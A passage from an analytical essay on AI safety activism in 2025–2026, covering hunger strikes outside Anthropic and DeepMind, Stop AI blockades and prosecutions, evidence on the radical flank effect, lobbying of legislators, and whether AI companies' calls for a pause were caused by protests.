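Madestam and colleagues estimate that each additional protester led to about 12 more Republican votes, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21. This assumes that rain mattered only because it kept people at home. If it also made the rallies duller or less newsworthy, the true number per protester would be lower. The difference between rainy and dry places does not depend on that assumption. The researchers repeated their analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none produced a combined effect as large.

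The effect of the Tea Party rallies lasted and stayed local. If the rallies had only shown politicians what voters already thought, it should have faded as other information arrived. The researchers think that people met at the rallies, formed groups and then persuaded their neighbours. Interviews with activists support this, since many local groups were started by organisers who had first met at a protest.

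Tea Party rallies drew an average of 815 protesters in each county that had one, only two to four times as many as the San Francisco AI march of July 2026. But the Tea Party rallied in more than 500 counties on the same day, and its supporters had a party to vote for 18 months later. Even if each of the 300 people who marched in London in February 2026 had also won over 12 voters, they would have added 3,600 votes across the city's 75 parliamentary constituencies, or about 48 in each. AI campaigners would probably gain more from the new organisers than from the votes.

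### Two hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and stopped eating. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). He wanted Anthropic to stop developing AI and to help halt the global race. He told Futurism that Dario Amodei also owed him an explanation, "to my face", of why Amodei thought he had the right to risk other people's lives.

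Days later Michaël Trazzi, who went on to organise the San Francisco marches, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him. Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter, only that Demis Hassabis publicly commit DeepMind to a conditional pause. Trazzi fainted and ended his strike on 11 September on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet and Reichstadter continued. Anthropic had made no public response by 14 September, and Reichstadter was still fasting on his 16th day.

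The hunger strikes divided people who shared the strikers' fears. One critic argued online that a hunger strike works when its target must either give in or look like a villain, and that AI companies would not change course because a few outsiders had stopped eating. He also thought Trazzi's demand was of little use, since the companies would never all agree to stop unless governments made them. Another sceptic thought the demand was clever, because DeepMind could accept it while giving up almost nothing and the campaign would gain a lot of publicity.

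Four months later, at Davos, Hassabis came close to accepting it when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him about a collective pause. His reply, "I think so", has been much repeated. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post, also quotes him as saying that he was already on record about this, and that it had always been his dream for researchers to collaborate as artificial general intelligence approached. If that is right, the hunger strike did not change his mind. It may have made journalists more likely to ask the question, but there is no evidence that Chang had the strike in mind.

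Trazzi (2026), in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, claims that the protest won support from DeepMind employees and coverage in The Verge and The Telegraph and on Sky News. The coverage is easy to confirm, but we have only his word for the support inside the company. The clearest effect was on other campaigners. Trazzi doubted that he would have gone to DeepMind without Reichstadter's example, and within a year he was leading marches of hundreds of people.

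### Blockades, prosecutions and violence

Reichstadter had used more disruptive tactics before his hunger strike. He founded Stop AI, and police had arrested him for chaining shut the doors of OpenAI's headquarters, according to The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development Outside Google DeepMind*. He was awaiting trial when he began the strike.

Other Stop AI members faced charges over blockades. They saw a trial as a chance to explain to a jury why they thought OpenAI was putting everyone's lives at risk. In November 2025 an investigator from the San Francisco public defender's office walked onto a theatre stage where Sam Altman was speaking and served him with a subpoena to appear as a witness. Footage spread widely. But a verdict could only settle whether the protesters had broken the law, not how dangerous OpenAI's systems are.

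A few people linked to the movement have been accused of much worse. Later that month, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after a man allegedly threatened to harm people at its offices. The company said he had been associated with Stop AI. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had warned the police and the AI companies about him.

In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned the attack. The suspect had posted on Stop AI's public forum, but anyone could post there, so this is very weak evidence that the group influenced him. Campaigners still have to deal with the association, because an employee who has sheltered from a threat may be less willing to stop and talk to protesters.

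Research gives campaigners no reason to tolerate violence. Chenoweth has found that organised armed violence makes otherwise nonviolent movements less likely to succeed, while unarmed violence by crowds has more ambiguous effects. Lone attackers fit neither category, but it is hard to see how an attack could help a campaign that wants AI companies to trust one another enough to stop development.

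### The radical flank effect

Some people defend disruptive groups on the grounds that they help moderate ones. A movement's more extreme groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones, which is called the radical flank effect. One participant in an online debate about PauseAI argued that officials will ignore a polite movement if they can do so without consequence, but that they have a reason to compromise if ignoring it drives people towards a more disruptive group. He cited Martin Luther King as the moderate alternative to Malcolm X. Another participant pointed out that King organised illegal sit-ins and marches, and that many Americans at the time would therefore not have regarded him as the moderate.

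Experimental evidence is mixed. In 2020 Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which about 3,400 participants read about protests by movements including animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump campaigns. Participants supported a movement less when its protesters did something extreme, such as blocking a motorway or vandalising property, and in five of the six experiments they were also less sympathetic to its cause. The researchers found that people thought the tactics immoral and identified less with the protesters.

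In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two experiments with 2,772 participants on fictional animal rights and climate groups, measuring support for a moderate group when a radical one was also active. The moderate group was described identically throughout, but it gained support and seemed more reasonable by comparison when the other group used radical tactics. A radical group with extreme demands but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

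The two results are compatible, because a blockade could make people dislike Stop AI and think better of PauseAI. Whether the movement gains overall depends on how much support each group wins or loses, and on whether people become less sympathetic to a pause itself. Participants in experiments pay closer attention than most people pay to the news.

A protest in November 2022 provided a more realistic test. About 45 supporters of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, climbed gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, and disrupted traffic for four days. Social Change Lab, which later ran the trial of AI messages, had YouGov survey 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. It rose most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, and support for climate policies did not fall.

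The increase was small, and the survey had no comparison group of people who had not heard about the protest. A United Nations climate summit opened in Egypt the day before the disruption began, which could also have improved opinions of environmental groups. Even so, the survey is evidence against the claim that blocking a road necessarily damages a whole movement. In 2024 a court sentenced five people to between four and five years in prison for planning the disruption, though judges later shortened the sentences.

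AI campaigns may benefit less because the benefit depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth was more than 50 years old and had its own reputation. Someone who sees a headline about Stop AI may not distinguish it from PauseAI or Stop the AI Race, and Trazzi has been both a hunger striker and the organiser of legal marches. If people see them all as one movement, Feinberg and his colleagues' finding is more likely to apply, and a blockade will probably reduce support for all of them. Nobody has yet surveyed the public before and after an AI blockade.

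### Briefing legislators

Campaigners can also talk to politicians directly, which takes fewer people and gives critics less to mock. This is ControlAI's main activity, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

PauseAI UK combines lobbying with protests. After a few dozen people protested at Google DeepMind in June 2025, the group published a letter, signed by 63 politicians, that accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. TIME magazine reported that DeepMind had not given the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A few months later, the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK also proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety, which took place that December, and drafted some of the speeches.

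The early access to Gemini 3 Pro is probably the best candidate for a concession won by any AI protest group. The group complained about a specific practice, and DeepMind then changed it. But the company had already promised such testing in principle, and may have planned to provide it for the next model anyway. If the campaign did cause the change, the politicians' signatures and the TIME article probably mattered more than the few dozen protesters. The protest may still have helped by giving the group a reason to approach politicians and reporters.

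Experimental evidence suggests that a little pressure can influence legislators. In a Michigan trial that Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole reported in 2015, constituents telephoned randomly chosen state legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made the legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. AI companies would fight a pause much harder than anyone fought that bill, and signing a letter commits a politician to very little. PauseAI UK was still campaigning for a new AI law in mid-2026.

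Lobbying therefore seems a better use of a small group's time than another small march, at least for winning modest rules. But it does not fully replace large marches, because a politician who agrees with the campaigners may still need evidence that voters care. This is why Saskia Bricmont asked PauseAI for more public support.

### Did protests move the companies?

During 2026 the leaders of several AI companies moved closer to the protesters' position. Each of their statements came shortly after a protest, but protests were so frequent by then that the timing is little evidence of influence. The table lists each development with the nearest earlier protest and other likely causes.

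| Development | Nearest earlier protest | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| January: Hassabis says he would support a collective pause | Hunger strike, September 2025 | A direct question; a view he says he already held |
| June: Anthropic asks for the option of a verified pause | March in San Francisco, 21 March | Rapid progress in AI; fear of losing control |
| July: Hassabis proposes a standards body and possible slowdown | March in San Francisco, 11 July | Researchers' proposals; fear of cyber attacks |
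| July: employees sign "Pacing the Frontier" | The same march | The Hugging Face break-in |
| September: Amodei calls on the industry to slow down | Protests outside Anthropic over the summer | Further incidents; researchers' warnings |

In June, Anthropic wrote that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" if it was joint and verifiable, according to Philstar (2026). It attributed its position to the speed of its own technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) reported that the company saw a risk of humans losing control and planned to study how a coordinated pause might work. Stop the AI Race had demanded something very close to this outside Anthropic's offices in March, but a company worried about its rivals would propose the same thing without any protesters.

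Hassabis published his proposal three days after the July march stopped outside DeepMind's San Francisco offices. He suggested that companies share new models with an American standards body 30 days before release. If the body found major risks, the companies could coordinate a slowdown. Three days is very little time to develop a detailed policy, and Semafor linked the proposal to "Plan A", a plan by influential researchers for international collaboration and a coordinated delay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that fear of cyber attacks had already pushed the Trump administration into improvised regulation twice that summer, which gave the companies a reason to shape whatever rules came next.

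The employees' petition has an even clearer alternative cause, the break-in at Hugging Face, which Fortune also linked to the petition. Protesters may still have made some employees more willing to sign. The simplest way to find out would be to ask the signatories whether they had talked to protesters and whether that had affected their decision.

By early September several researchers at the companies were speaking out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once people understand the stakes, and Jacob Coxon announced two days later that he was leaving Anthropic. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributed the change of mood to the companies' own breakthroughs. Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an agreed pace of development and international cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace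 the Frontier*, published on 12 September. That was five days before that month's march, so the march could not have prompted the essay.

The differences between companies also suggest that executives' later statements owed more to what they already believed than to protests. Protesters had marched on both Meta and DeepMind in London, yet Mark Zuckerberg said in July that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", The Next Web reported. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but nobody leading Meta had.

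Protests by insiders or by people with a direct grievance have sometimes had clearer results. Pi and colleagues cite two cases. In August 2020 the British government withdrew an algorithm that had lowered many pupils' exam grades, four days after the results came out and pupils began protesting. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract called Project Maven after thousands of its employees objected. The pupils could point to their own grades, and Google needed the employees who were complaining, but members of the public protesting outside an AI company's offices have neither advantage.

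Even clear victories can be temporary. After the Maven protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes and found that success was often partial or reversible. They also list strategic concession and delay among the ways institutions resist demands. A company that says it would support a pause if every rival joins could be sincere or could be buying time. Campaigners could tell which by asking the company what it has done to make verification possible.

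### The case that protests failed or did harm

Critics outside the movement say the protests have achieved nothing and persuaded nobody. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Welborn (2026) shared a conservative commentator's account of the September march in San Francisco. The commentator took the custom T-shirts and careful message as signs that the protest was not grassroots. Printed T-shirts are cheap, so they are poor evidence of a wealthy backer. The piece is better evidence that a small crowd invites ridicule. It also quoted a New York Post report that some technology executives had dismissed the alarm.

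Others dismiss the statements that campaigners regard as progress. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, noted that heads of AI companies had signed the July petition. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, according to The Next Web. Other critics suspect large developers of supporting safety rules because smaller competitors would struggle to follow them. If either is right, protesters who welcome these statements may be helping the companies they oppose.

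One critic also worries that the campaigns could succeed and make matters worse. The critic expects a pause on large training runs to push researchers to get more out of each chip, which would make dangerous systems cheaper to build and harder to detect. This objection is to the pause itself and would apply equally if campaigners won it by lobbying.

There is little evidence so far that protests have damaged support for a pause, because nobody has measured opinion before and after one. Most of the public has probably never heard of these groups, which limits both the harm and the good they can do. Any damage is more likely to be among people who have dealt with them, such as politicians, journalists and AI company employees. Researchers would learn more about what the protests have achieved from a few dozen interviews with such people than from another estimate of crowd size.
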